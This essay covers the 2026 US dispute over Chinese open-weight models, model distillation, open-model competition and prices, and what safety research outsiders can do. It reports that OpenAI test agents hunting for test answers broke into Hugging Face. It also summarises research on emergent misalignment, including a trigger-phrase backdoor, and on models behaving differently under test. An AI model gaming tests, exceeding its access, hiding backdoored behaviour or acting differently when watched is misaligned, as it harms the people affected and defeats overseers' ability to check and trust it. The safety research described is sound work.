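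The developer's control would depend largely on where the copies are. If government engineers worked on the developer's computers, the developer could see what they did and cut off access. If the copies went onto classified networks, the developer would have only a contract to rely on, as Anthropic did.

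## The 2026 dispute over restricting open weights

In June 2026 the US government took a closed model off the market by writing to one company. In July officials considered how to limit the use of Chinese open models, which anyone could download and no American company controlled. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, had advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being. It recommended continuing to gather evidence on the risks so the government could act if they grew. Two years later the models were far stronger, and most of the best open ones were Chinese.

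### Kimi K3 and the distillation accusations

Some officials already wanted to act against Chinese AI companies before Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in April that China was stealing American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. By mid-June a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

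K3 intensified the dispute because it performed nearly as well as the best American models at a much lower price. Within a week, Kratsios had accused Moonshot of distilling it from Fable, Anthropic's strongest generally available model. He also accused Moonshot of illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips. Moonshot denies distilling American models.

Distilling a rival's model at scale takes far more answers than one customer would plausibly buy. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, federal investigators found cases in which Chinese developers collected these answers through fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where requests come from. In a joint 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted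 this way.

The timing makes the specific charge about Fable harder to support, because the June export order meant Fable was on sale for only about 18 days before K3 came out. That is enough time to use Fable's answers in the final stages of training, but probably not to build so large a model on them. Moonshot could have collected answers from older Claude models for much longer.

Anthropic has since tried to make distillation harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes the measures Anthropic announced in October. Users can no longer edit a conversation's history to draw out the model's reasoning, which is valuable training material. A two-stage detector looks for bulk extraction, and Anthropic cuts the quotas of suspected accounts, bans them, or charges them for requests that return nothing useful. The company said these measures reduced the reasoning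 text that others could extract by 90% to 99%, but also lost it some revenue and disrupted some honest customers.

If distillation is the main reason Chinese models stay close behind, the gap should now widen. Even if it does, it would be hard to be sure of the cause, because new American rules on rented chips are also slowing the Chinese companies down.

In July, the White House chief of staff and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries discussed much stronger action, including sanctioning the Chinese developers, putting them on the trade blacklist, and banning American cloud companies from doing business with them, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. The cloud ban would have hurt K3 in particular, since few customers own machines that can run it. Officials also considered milder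 steps, such as procurement rules and security warnings that would discourage businesses from using Chinese models without forbidding it, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

### The letter of 24 July

American companies that use these models objected quickly. According to AI Central, the Little Tech Association wrote to the White House on 22 July on behalf of 179 startups that needed cheap foreign models to stay in business. Two days later a group that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

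The signatories argue that open weights let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without training their own. They also argue that open weights let customers keep control of their data and avoid depending on one supplier. They expect open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip companies.

Their safety argument is more contentious. They concede that developers lose control of published weights and that altered versions are difficult to trace, but they argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use. They add that many outside researchers can find faults in an open model, whereas a closed one may fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. In their view, relying on a few closed models would also concentrate the risk of failure. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions"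 and to pay for computing power and shared training data instead.

The letter also defends distillation as a common and legitimate technique, which surprised Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The signatories want the law to deal separately with "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". They don't define "unlawful", so both companies that forbid distillation in their terms of service and companies that depend on it could sign.

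The word "China" does not appear in the letter, although the models officials were considering restricting were Chinese. The omission made the letter easier to sign, because a company could support open weights as an American cause without defending Moonshot.

The letter had 25 signatories on its first day. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing and that they would gain most from a crackdown. A day later, Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) listed 32 names, including OpenAI, and Google had joined by the end of the weekend. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, but Anthropic had not.

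### Amodei's reply

Critics took the missing signature as proof that Anthropic wanted the government to protect its business. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had already written that the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open source competition", as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. On 27 July Dario Amodei replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models.

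Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build stronger AI than the United States has and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger does not depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model may be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret for the army. He also fears that people will use strong models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open models may be riskier here, because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. But banning American businesses from using open models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

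He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling.
- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which in his view lets Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

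Amodei accepted much of the letter, including its points about access and customers' control. He rejected the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily favours defenders. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, where defence can take years, and he wanted tests to settle both questions.

Amodei's argument against a ban is stronger than his critics allowed, but penalties for distillation could affect customers in much the same way. If the government sanctioned Moonshot for distillation, American hosts might have to stop dealing with it, and many American customers would lose Kimi, much as they would under a ban. Amodei can consistently oppose a ban on open weights and support such penalties, but the difference would be slight for a business that relies on Kimi. The distinction would matter for DeepSeek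 or Z.ai only if the government applied the penalties case by case, based on evidence.

AI Central observes that the proposals also suit Anthropic commercially, because chip controls and action against distillation protect its investment in training. The testing requirement is less convenient, since Anthropic would have to submit its own models. Amodei adds that testing would work only if the Chinese government took part. He thinks this is possible because China has its own reasons to fear AI-designed biological weapons.

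### What Z.ai's GLM models show

The letter and the reply differ on whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Two models from the Chinese developer Z.ai provide some of the best evidence, but they support different conclusions.

According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were test models looking for the answers to tests that OpenAI's staff had set them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that closed models refused to help analyse the attack because staff had to submit large amounts of the intruder's real commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company's head of machine learning, Yacine Jernite, told CNBC that Fable 5 was one of the models it tried, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta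 warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*. Jernite said Hugging Face contained the attack very quickly using GLM 5.2, which it ran on its own computers instead.

GLM 5.2 did not refuse to help, and using it kept the attacker's data, including the passwords and keys in it, inside Hugging Face. Only the second benefit depends on having the weights. A closed developer can vet genuine defenders in advance so that its model doesn't refuse them, but to keep the data inside the customer's network, it would have to hand over a private copy of the model.

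Attackers can get the same help. In an assessment finished on 8 July, CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model at its release. It also found that the model's safeguards don't stop it from helping an AI agent develop working attacks, and that they blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models used for comparison. GLM-5.2 resisted users' attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models did, but CAISI notes in its full assessment that this gives little protection once someone hosts the model themselves.

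AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months for open models from the first nine months of 2025. A shorter gap leaves Anthropic's Glasswing partners less time to repair their systems.

Z.ai went further with GLM-5.3 in August. It trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai compared, it came third on a test of developing attacks, behind those two models.

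At first Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners and held back the weights. An expert at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI told Baptista and Chen of Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed a release for safety reasons before. Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, it published the weights on 25 August, less than two weeks after the launch. The screening and monitoring therefore no longer apply to people who run the model themselves.

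Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills close to those of the best models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may be exaggerated. American and British government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 attack-development tasks, and it never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome. The strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks. The result is reassuring about K3, but it doesn't carry over to GLM-5.3, which Z.ai trained specifically for this kind of work.

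Hugging Face's experience is one real case of an open model helping with defence, but it provides no estimate of what attackers gain. The results for GLM-5.3 show ability and a lack of control but no actual harm, so they don't settle Amodei's question for hacking. They do make it hard to believe that delaying publication of the weights by a few days protects anyone for long. The next step would be to count attacks that used GLM-5.3, but people who run a model on their own machines leave little trace of which one they used.

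### What the government decided

The administration dropped the harshest options for now and turned to making American models more competitive, according to The Decoder. On 4 August, White House officials told American AI companies that open-weight models from Chinese rivals would not go through the administration's new safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Companies submit their strongest models for these tests voluntarily, under an order President Trump signed in June.

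This was a defeat for Amodei's proposal, and it makes little sense as safety policy, because testing before release is most useful for a model that can't be withdrawn afterwards. In practice it probably changed less than it seems, because Chinese companies had no duty to join a voluntary American programme, and government testers can download and examine open models, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2.

As of 18 November, according to Hindustan Times, US officials had not restricted or punished any Chinese AI company over its models. They were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Airbnb, for example, uses Alibaba's Qwen in its customer service agent, and says it runs only a limited number of Chinese models, all through American service providers. The US government has also used Qwen, on a website for searching proposed regulations,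 even though the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

The administration moved furthest on chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule is close to what Amodei asked for, though a scandal over Nvidia's sales to China was also pushing politicians in that direction.

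Members of Congress have proposed limits on what the government itself may use:

- The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying or using models from "foreign entities of concern", including inside other companies' software.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's draft defence bill would bar the Defense Department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. It extends to models that others substantially derive from them by fine-tuning or distillation.
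- The two House chairmen recommended on 20 November that the government ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

Section 1651 would probably apply to Composer 2, because Cursor built it on a version of Kimi. Cursor could still sell it to everyone except the military. But a company with both military and other customers may prefer not to maintain two products, so a purchasing rule can discourage the use of Chinese models well beyond the government. None of the three proposals had become law in the form described here, though the defence bill was still moving through Congress at the start of December.

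The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, by contrast, would promote American open models without imposing any restrictions. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a statement from the office of the bill's sponsor, the Commerce Department would have to find out what keeps people from adopting these models and help remove those barriers. It would also publish assessments of the leading models from foreign adversaries, covering data security, censorship, safeguards and help with weapons, and compare their cost and performance with those of American models.

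Evans, a Republican, introduced the bill on 27 August, and a House subcommittee passed it on 1 September. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th)* lists the bill as still in committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that eleven other AI measures had cleared committee by mid-September and none had reached the House floor. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

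Supporters of this approach hope that better American models will displace Chinese ones. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) wants the government to make safer open models a national priority for that reason. American models could reduce dependence on China, but changing only the models' country of origin would not address Amodei's fear of misuse.

### Whether the grid predicted the positions

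Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, called the dispute a "cage fight over the future of the AI industry" and thought it was mostly about money, according to The Decoder. If so, companies that sell closed models should have wanted restrictions on open ones, and companies that publish weights should have opposed them. The table compares each developer's releases at the time of the letter with what it did in the dispute.

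| Developer | Models in July 2026 | Large income besides its models | Signed the letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Open | Chips | First day |
| Mistral | Mostly open | Some, from services | First day |
| Meta | Best model closed, older ones open | Advertising | First day |
| OpenAI | Best models closed, two smaller ones open | None comparable | A day later |
| Google | Best models closed, smaller ones open | Advertising, cloud computing | Within three days |
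| Anthropic | Closed | None comparable | No |

The grid works for Nvidia, Mistral and Anthropic. It fails for OpenAI and Google if one judges them by their main products, and for Meta, which had started selling access to a closed model that same month. If one counts all their releases, these three companies have models in both rows, so the grid makes no clear prediction about them.

Companies' other sources of income explain their positions better. Google can earn money from open models by running them in its cloud, and The Decoder lists it with Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta among the companies whose executives worried that OpenAI and Anthropic would persuade the White House to restrict open weights. Google's late signature therefore seems to reflect hesitation about the letter more than support for restrictions. Microsoft is an even clearer case, because it is a large shareholder in OpenAI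 and still took a leading part in the letter. It also sells cloud computing to customers who run other companies' models.

OpenAI remains the exception, because it depends on selling closed models but signed the letter anyway. Signing required little of it, since the letter doesn't commit signatories to publishing anything and OpenAI had already released gpt-oss. The New York Times reported that OpenAI, like Anthropic, had cited national security in pushing for restrictions on Chinese rivals. Brockman said he had taken no part in any talks with the administration about a ban, and Altman welcomed the letter the day it came out. OpenAI told the newspaper that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress is a reason for a national framework. All of this is consistent with OpenAI supporting open weights in general while wanting less competition from Kimi. The grid fits OpenAI's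 reported lobbying but not its decision to sign.

Nonprofits' positions are harder to determine. EleutherAI, which made Pythia, signed, but the Allen Institute for AI did not. The institute publishes more of its work than almost any signatory, so its absence does not suggest that it favours restrictions.

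## What open release does to competition

The signatories of the July letter expected open weights to increase competition among model developers, cloud companies and chip makers. This requires open models to be good enough substitutes for closed ones, and customers to be willing to switch. Test scores give some evidence of the quality of open models. The evidence on prices and use comes mostly from platforms that route requests to many models, which handle only a small part of the market.

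### How far behind open models are

Researchers usually express the gap as the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open one. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an Artificial Analysis index whose scores are comparable over time. For each open model, he counted the days from when a closed model on public sale first scored at least as high to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and came out on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached that level. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the gap had grown to 93 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open model, was 177 days behind. Fable 5.2, the best closed model on sale, scored 368.

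Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, made a similar calculation using an index owned by their employer, Epoch AI. For each day from January to May 2026, they took the best open model and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three in Epoch's October 2025 estimate.

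Epoch's rule allows for error, which tends to shorten the gap. For example, Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, a score of 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Raschka's rule would put Kimi at least five months behind. But the error range on Kimi's score is about 148 to 159, so some later closed models may not count as significantly better under Epoch's rule. Epoch's average gap is still longer than Raschka's 93 days, probably because it covers an earlier period and uses different tests.

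The gap also depends on the kind of work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for hacking, where Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open model, and one of about seven months for reasoning about photos of half-built furniture. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident. If developers of open models do this more often than developers of closed models, the usual estimates are too low.

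All these estimates compare open models with the best closed model on sale. The true gap may be longer because, as Raschka points out, companies may have stronger unreleased models. But many customers don't use the leading model. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that when Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro in October, the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' main index.

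### Whether open models lower prices

Open models are cheaper largely because several hosts can sell the same model. In late 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5, while 16 hosts competed to sell DeepSeek-V3, according to *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025).

Large price differences remained in 2026. Kimi K3 cost about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8, a closed model with a similar score on Artificial Analysis' main index, and a third as much as Fable 5, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese summary of work by the research firm RedMonk. PYMNTS's *Amazon Enters the Open Model Race With Ergo* reports that Ergo costs a tenth as much as the closed models that outperform it. Prices per token can overstate the saving, though, because a weaker model may need more attempts to finish a job.

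Two studies compare prices more carefully, both with data from OpenRouter, which gives programmers a single API for hundreds of open and closed models. Nagle and Yue collected daily prices and use from May to September 2025 and matched the models to their test scores. The average price of closed models, weighted by use, was about six times that of open ones. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the open models that people used scored about 90% as high as the closed ones. The average time open models took to match the best closed score on this test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025.

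They then simulated what would happen if everyone using a closed model switched to an open one whenever it was both stronger and cheaper. In the simulation, average prices fell by more than 70%. Across a market of about $35 billion, a drop of that size would have saved customers $24.8 billion in 2025.

There is good reason to be very cautious about this estimate. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and the calculation leaves out the cost of switching and everything about a model that test scores don't measure. Nagle is also chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software. The $24.8 billion probably includes some waste, but also a lot that customers deliberately paid for, such as reliability or a supplier they trusted.

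Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, added records of how firms used AI models on Microsoft's cloud. Using a regression on 152 models listed on OpenRouter, they estimated that an open model cost about 13% as much as a closed model with the same intelligence score and other similar features (a coefficient of about −2 on the natural logarithm of price). Some of the researchers work for Microsoft or Amazon, which sell access to both kinds of model. The study has the same weakness as Nagle and Yue's, since an intelligence score may miss differences that customers care about.

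Both studies show that customers who choose open models pay much less per token. It is less clear that open models force closed developers to cut their prices. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers mostly kept their models at launch prices. Weighted by use, open-model prices changed in 10.5% of weekly observations, compared with 0.9% for closed models. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 4 at almost the same price as the previous version, though competition may still have helped its customers by pushing it to offer a better model at that price.

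The price of performance comparable to GPT-4 fell from about $20 per million tokens three years ago to about $0.40 in mid-2026, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, which summarises a report by Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. Mozilla attributes much of the drop to Meta's Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek. But Mozilla campaigns for open models, and better chips and more efficient models would have lowered prices too.

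Open models can also get more expensive. DeepSeek raised its output prices by 2.3 to 4.6 times on 16 August 2026, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes as the first rise in an open model's list price. Its customers could move to another host and keep the same model, whereas customers of a closed developer would have to pay more or change models.

### How much customers switch

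Open models' share of the market depends on whether one counts text, money or users. The table combines results from Nagle and Yue and from Mozilla with figures for the Vercel platform from Gillin's *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (2026).

| Measure | Period | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of text on OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 21% |
| Share of spending on OpenRouter | May to September 2025 | 4% |
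| Share of text on Vercel | December 2025 | 7% |
| Share of text on Vercel | August 2026 | 56% |
| Developers using them | 2026 survey | 79% (closed models: 71%) |
| Large enterprises using them | Mid-2026 | 57% (closed models: 73%) |

In August 2026, eight of the ten models that handled the most text on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight were Chinese. These rankings could change quickly. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open models' share on OpenRouter rose from about 25% to 45% between January and August 2025, then fell back to 25% by December after Elon Musk's xAI released a popular closed model for coding. The size of that peak is uncertain, because Nagle and Yue found a share of no more than 30% on the same platform that summer.

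Low prices explain much of the difference between open models' share of text and their share of spending. If open models handled 56% of the text, as they did on Vercel in August, and cost a sixth as much as closed ones, they would receive only 17.5% of the spending.

Habit seems to be part of why customers paid for closed models that were both weaker and more expensive than open ones. Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and that most of the others sent over 90% of their requests to one model. When Anthropic released a new Sonnet, demand shifted to it mainly from older Sonnets. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don't Tell Us* reports more generally that few customers leave one developer for another's new release.

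Switching also costs money. In an interview for Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?*, Nagle explains that companies build software around a particular model and refine it over time, so switching means redoing some of that work. He thinks some worries are mistaken, such as the fear that using an open model makes a company's private data public. In Mozilla's survey of about 1,400 developers, 27% named the cost of computing as a challenge with open models, 26% named security or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models weren't good enough.

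Closed models are still better at some of the most valuable work. On a test of professional tasks, Fable 5 scored 92 Elo points above Kimi K3, which implies that judges comparing their answers would prefer Fable's about 63% of the time. For a law firm, a small improvement in quality may be worth more than everything it spends on tokens.

Much other work doesn't need the best model. Dhruv Amin, whose company Anything makes a tool for building apps, told Gillin that using the best models for everything was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automation. If so, open models will compete hardest for the cheapest work, and closed developers will keep much of the revenue even as their share of text shrinks.

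### Whether openness disperses power

Anyone may download an open model, but the largest ones need expensive machines to run. Mozilla's recommended setup for Kimi K3 uses at least 64 specialised chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At $2 per chip-hour, the price Ai2 used for OLMo, 64 chips would cost about $1.1 million a year, regardless of how many requests they handled. vLLM, a widely used program for running models, can run K3 on only eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, but serving many customers takes several such groups.

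Smaller models spread more widely but are weaker. In September, the best open model was three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis' main index. The best open model that fits on a single server was ten points behind, and the best that fits on a single chip was 23 points behind. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware catch up with the leading models of a given time within a year. Openness therefore gives ordinary users control over models about as capable as last year's best, but people who want the newest open models mostly depend on someone else to host them.

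Competition among hosts has grown. Demirer and colleagues counted 27 hosts on OpenRouter in November 2024 and 90 in December 2025, mainly because new companies entered the market to run open models. But hosts cluster around popular models. In the last month of their data, 137 open models had only one host and 14 had ten or more. Customers of a model with one host could in theory move, but they would first have to persuade another company to run it or run it themselves.

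The new licences further limit competition to host the largest models. Moonshot and Meta both require hosts with more than $20 million in annual revenue to reach an agreement with them. Few companies below that limit can afford to run a model as large as K3 for many customers, so most serious competitors need the developer's consent. This gives Moonshot some of the control over price that a closed developer has, though it can't withdraw the model from people who use it only for their own work.

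Other companies are gaining control over how customers find and reach models. The payments company Stripe bought OpenRouter in August 2026 for $7.5 billion, according to Gillin, and Nvidia bought Hugging Face in September for nearly $13 billion. Nvidia also sells most of the chips that hosts need, so it receives some of the money that customers no longer pay to a model's developer.

Developers that build on open models also rely heavily on a few families. From late 2023 to March 2026, 70% of new models adapted from existing ones were based on Alibaba's Qwen family, according to Technically, and Llama's share fell from about 40% to 10%. Alibaba can't take back the models it has published, but it can keep later ones closed, as it did with Qwen4-Max. People who had built on Qwen would then have to stay with an ageing model, pay Alibaba or start again with another family.

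Open release therefore disperses some kinds of power more than others. It protects customers from a developer that raises prices or withdraws a model, but does much less to protect them from the companies that own the chips and data centres. A government that wants to restrict a very large open model can still pressure the few companies that host it.

### Whether free models discourage investment

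Dean Ball objected that open models make it unprofitable to train new models. A company that sells a closed model has to earn back the cost of training it before someone publishes an equally good free one.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model costs $3 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a free equivalent appears, then nothing. If the equivalent takes four months to appear, the developer makes a $1 billion profit; if it takes two, the developer loses $1 billion. Fewer companies would then be able to pay for training, and the survivors might face less competition. The objection that open release could reduce competition is therefore stronger when free equivalents appear sooner.

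Income from a closed model doesn't stop when a free equivalent appears. Nagle and Yue found that customers keep paying for closed models that are weaker and more expensive than open ones, which is bad for those customers but gives developers longer to recover their costs. The market is also growing fast enough for both kinds of developer to gain. In June 2026, OpenRouter's customers used two-thirds more text from the leading American developers' models than in May, while their use of the leading Chinese models tripled, according to Mint's *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

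The number of developers hasn't fallen either. On OpenRouter it rose from 43 to 85 during 2025, and 75 of the 85 made open models. The number of closed developers stayed at ten from April onwards. This count includes companies that train fairly small models, so it doesn't show how many can afford to train the most expensive ones. Amazon's release of Ergo in December 2026 suggests that rich companies still find it worthwhile to enter the market, but Amazon expects to earn its money from cloud computing.

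Lower returns might reduce the number of open models before they reduce investment in closed ones, because developers of open models may run short of money first. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, said in 2025 that open models are expensive to build and often have no clear way to recover the cost, according to @IT. Companies with another business can cover the loss. China supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a state fund of about $8 billion, yet Moonshot still wants a share of large hosts' revenue. Start-ups with no other business and no state support may have to ask for payment too, or stop publishing their best models.

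Björkegren used bond yields to study investors' expectations. A bond's yield is the annual return an investor gets from holding it, and yields tend to rise when investors expect faster economic growth or more borrowing. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* covers 24 closed and 23 open releases between late 2022 and 2025, and tracks yields on long-term US government bonds from 15 trading days before each release to 15 after. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around the median closed release and rose by about the same amount around the median open release. With the two groups pooled, the effect was close to zero. Neither a model's quality nor whether a Chinese company made it explained the difference.

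One possible reason is that an open model leads many companies to borrow money for their own machines and models. Openness would then encourage investment by companies that use AI, even if it discourages some investment by those that train it. But investors may instead have been reacting to who would gain from AI, or to unrelated news on the same days. In some of Björkegren's tests, the rise around open releases was hard to distinguish from the general trend, so the study is only weak evidence against the objection. Better evidence would be a record of which developers abandoned a large training run and whether they did so because a free rival had appeared.

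### What public models add so far

Public and nonprofit models such as Apertus and OLMo have added little competition on price or quality. Customers who want a cheap substitute for Claude can choose Kimi or GLM, which are much stronger and available from commercial hosts. OLMo does come with the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Mozilla reviewed 16 other notable open releases and found that none did.

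Their published data and training recipes may help competition indirectly by making it cheaper for new developers to enter the market. However, Nvidia publishes much of the same material for stronger models.

Public models matter more where there is little commercial competition. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. The broadcaster's licence keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Apertus meets a similar need by translating confidential documents for the canton of Ticino. A public body would have to run a strong model for very large numbers of people to affect what companies charge, and the services that now offer Apertus are far smaller than that.

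## Who can do safety research on which models

Apertus and OLMo have little effect on prices, but they let outsiders study how training shaped a model's behavior, which the developers of stronger models keep private. Safety researchers want to know whether a model will help someone cause serious harm or act against the people it serves, and how to prevent that. How much they can learn depends on what the developer gives them.

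### What each kind of research needs

Anyone with API access can send a model requests and study the replies, which is enough to measure how often it refuses dangerous requests or to find a trick that gets past its safeguards. The results can be hard to repeat, because the developer may change or withdraw the model. Someone who tests Claude Fable on the riskiest subjects may instead get replies from the older model that handles blocked requests.

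Behavioural tests have also become less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so elsewhere. One way to avoid this problem is to look inside the model. As a model works on a request, it produces activations, which are long lists of numbers calculated at each step. Researchers look for patterns in the activations that accompany a behaviour such as lying, then strengthen or weaken those patterns to see whether the behaviour changes. To do this, they need the model's weights or a developer willing to run the experiment for them.

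Researchers can't tell from the weights alone where a pattern in a model came from. They also need the training data, the code and the checkpoints. To prove that some part of the data caused a behaviour, they usually have to retrain the model without it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need both the weights and information about training, because they miss too many faults if they can only send the model requests.

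| Question | What a researcher needs | Where outsiders can get it |
|---|---|---|
| How does the model behave? | An API | Most models on sale |
| How does further training change it? | A fine-tuning service or the weights | Some closed models, all open ones |
| What happens inside it? | The weights | Open models |
| What in its training caused this? | Data, code and checkpoints | OLMo, Apertus, Pythia |
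| Would different training have prevented it? | Data, code and enough chips to train from scratch | Small models, in practice |
| How does the developer use models it hasn't released? | Internal records and staff | Only by agreement with the company |

### Emergent misalignment

Researchers have studied emergent misalignment at most of these levels. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts behaving badly on unrelated subjects.

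In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues paid OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and didn't warn the user about them. They then asked the fine-tuned model open-ended questions, for example about its wishes or its view of humans and AI. On eight chosen questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

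In a further experiment, the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a security class. The model trained on these examples stayed well behaved, so the apparent intention to deceive seems to matter more than the code. The team also trained a version to write flawed code only when the request contained a trigger phrase. That version gave misaligned answers only when the phrase was present, so someone testing it through an API without knowing the phrase would have missed the problem.

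The experiment gave weaker results when repeated on open models. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct behaved most like GPT-4o but gave misaligned answers only about 5% of the time.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues then looked for better examples to study, replacing the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice on extreme sports. Their fine-tuned open models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and more than 99% of the answers still made sense. The effect appeared in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, even in a Qwen model with half a billion weights, small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

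The same group then examined the activations in a Qwen model with 14 billion weights and, in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), reported a pattern that separated misaligned answers from normal ones. Removing this pattern from models trained on different bad data also removed most of their misalignment. Different kinds of bad advice seem to change a model in much the same way. Nobody could have learned this from the model's answers alone.

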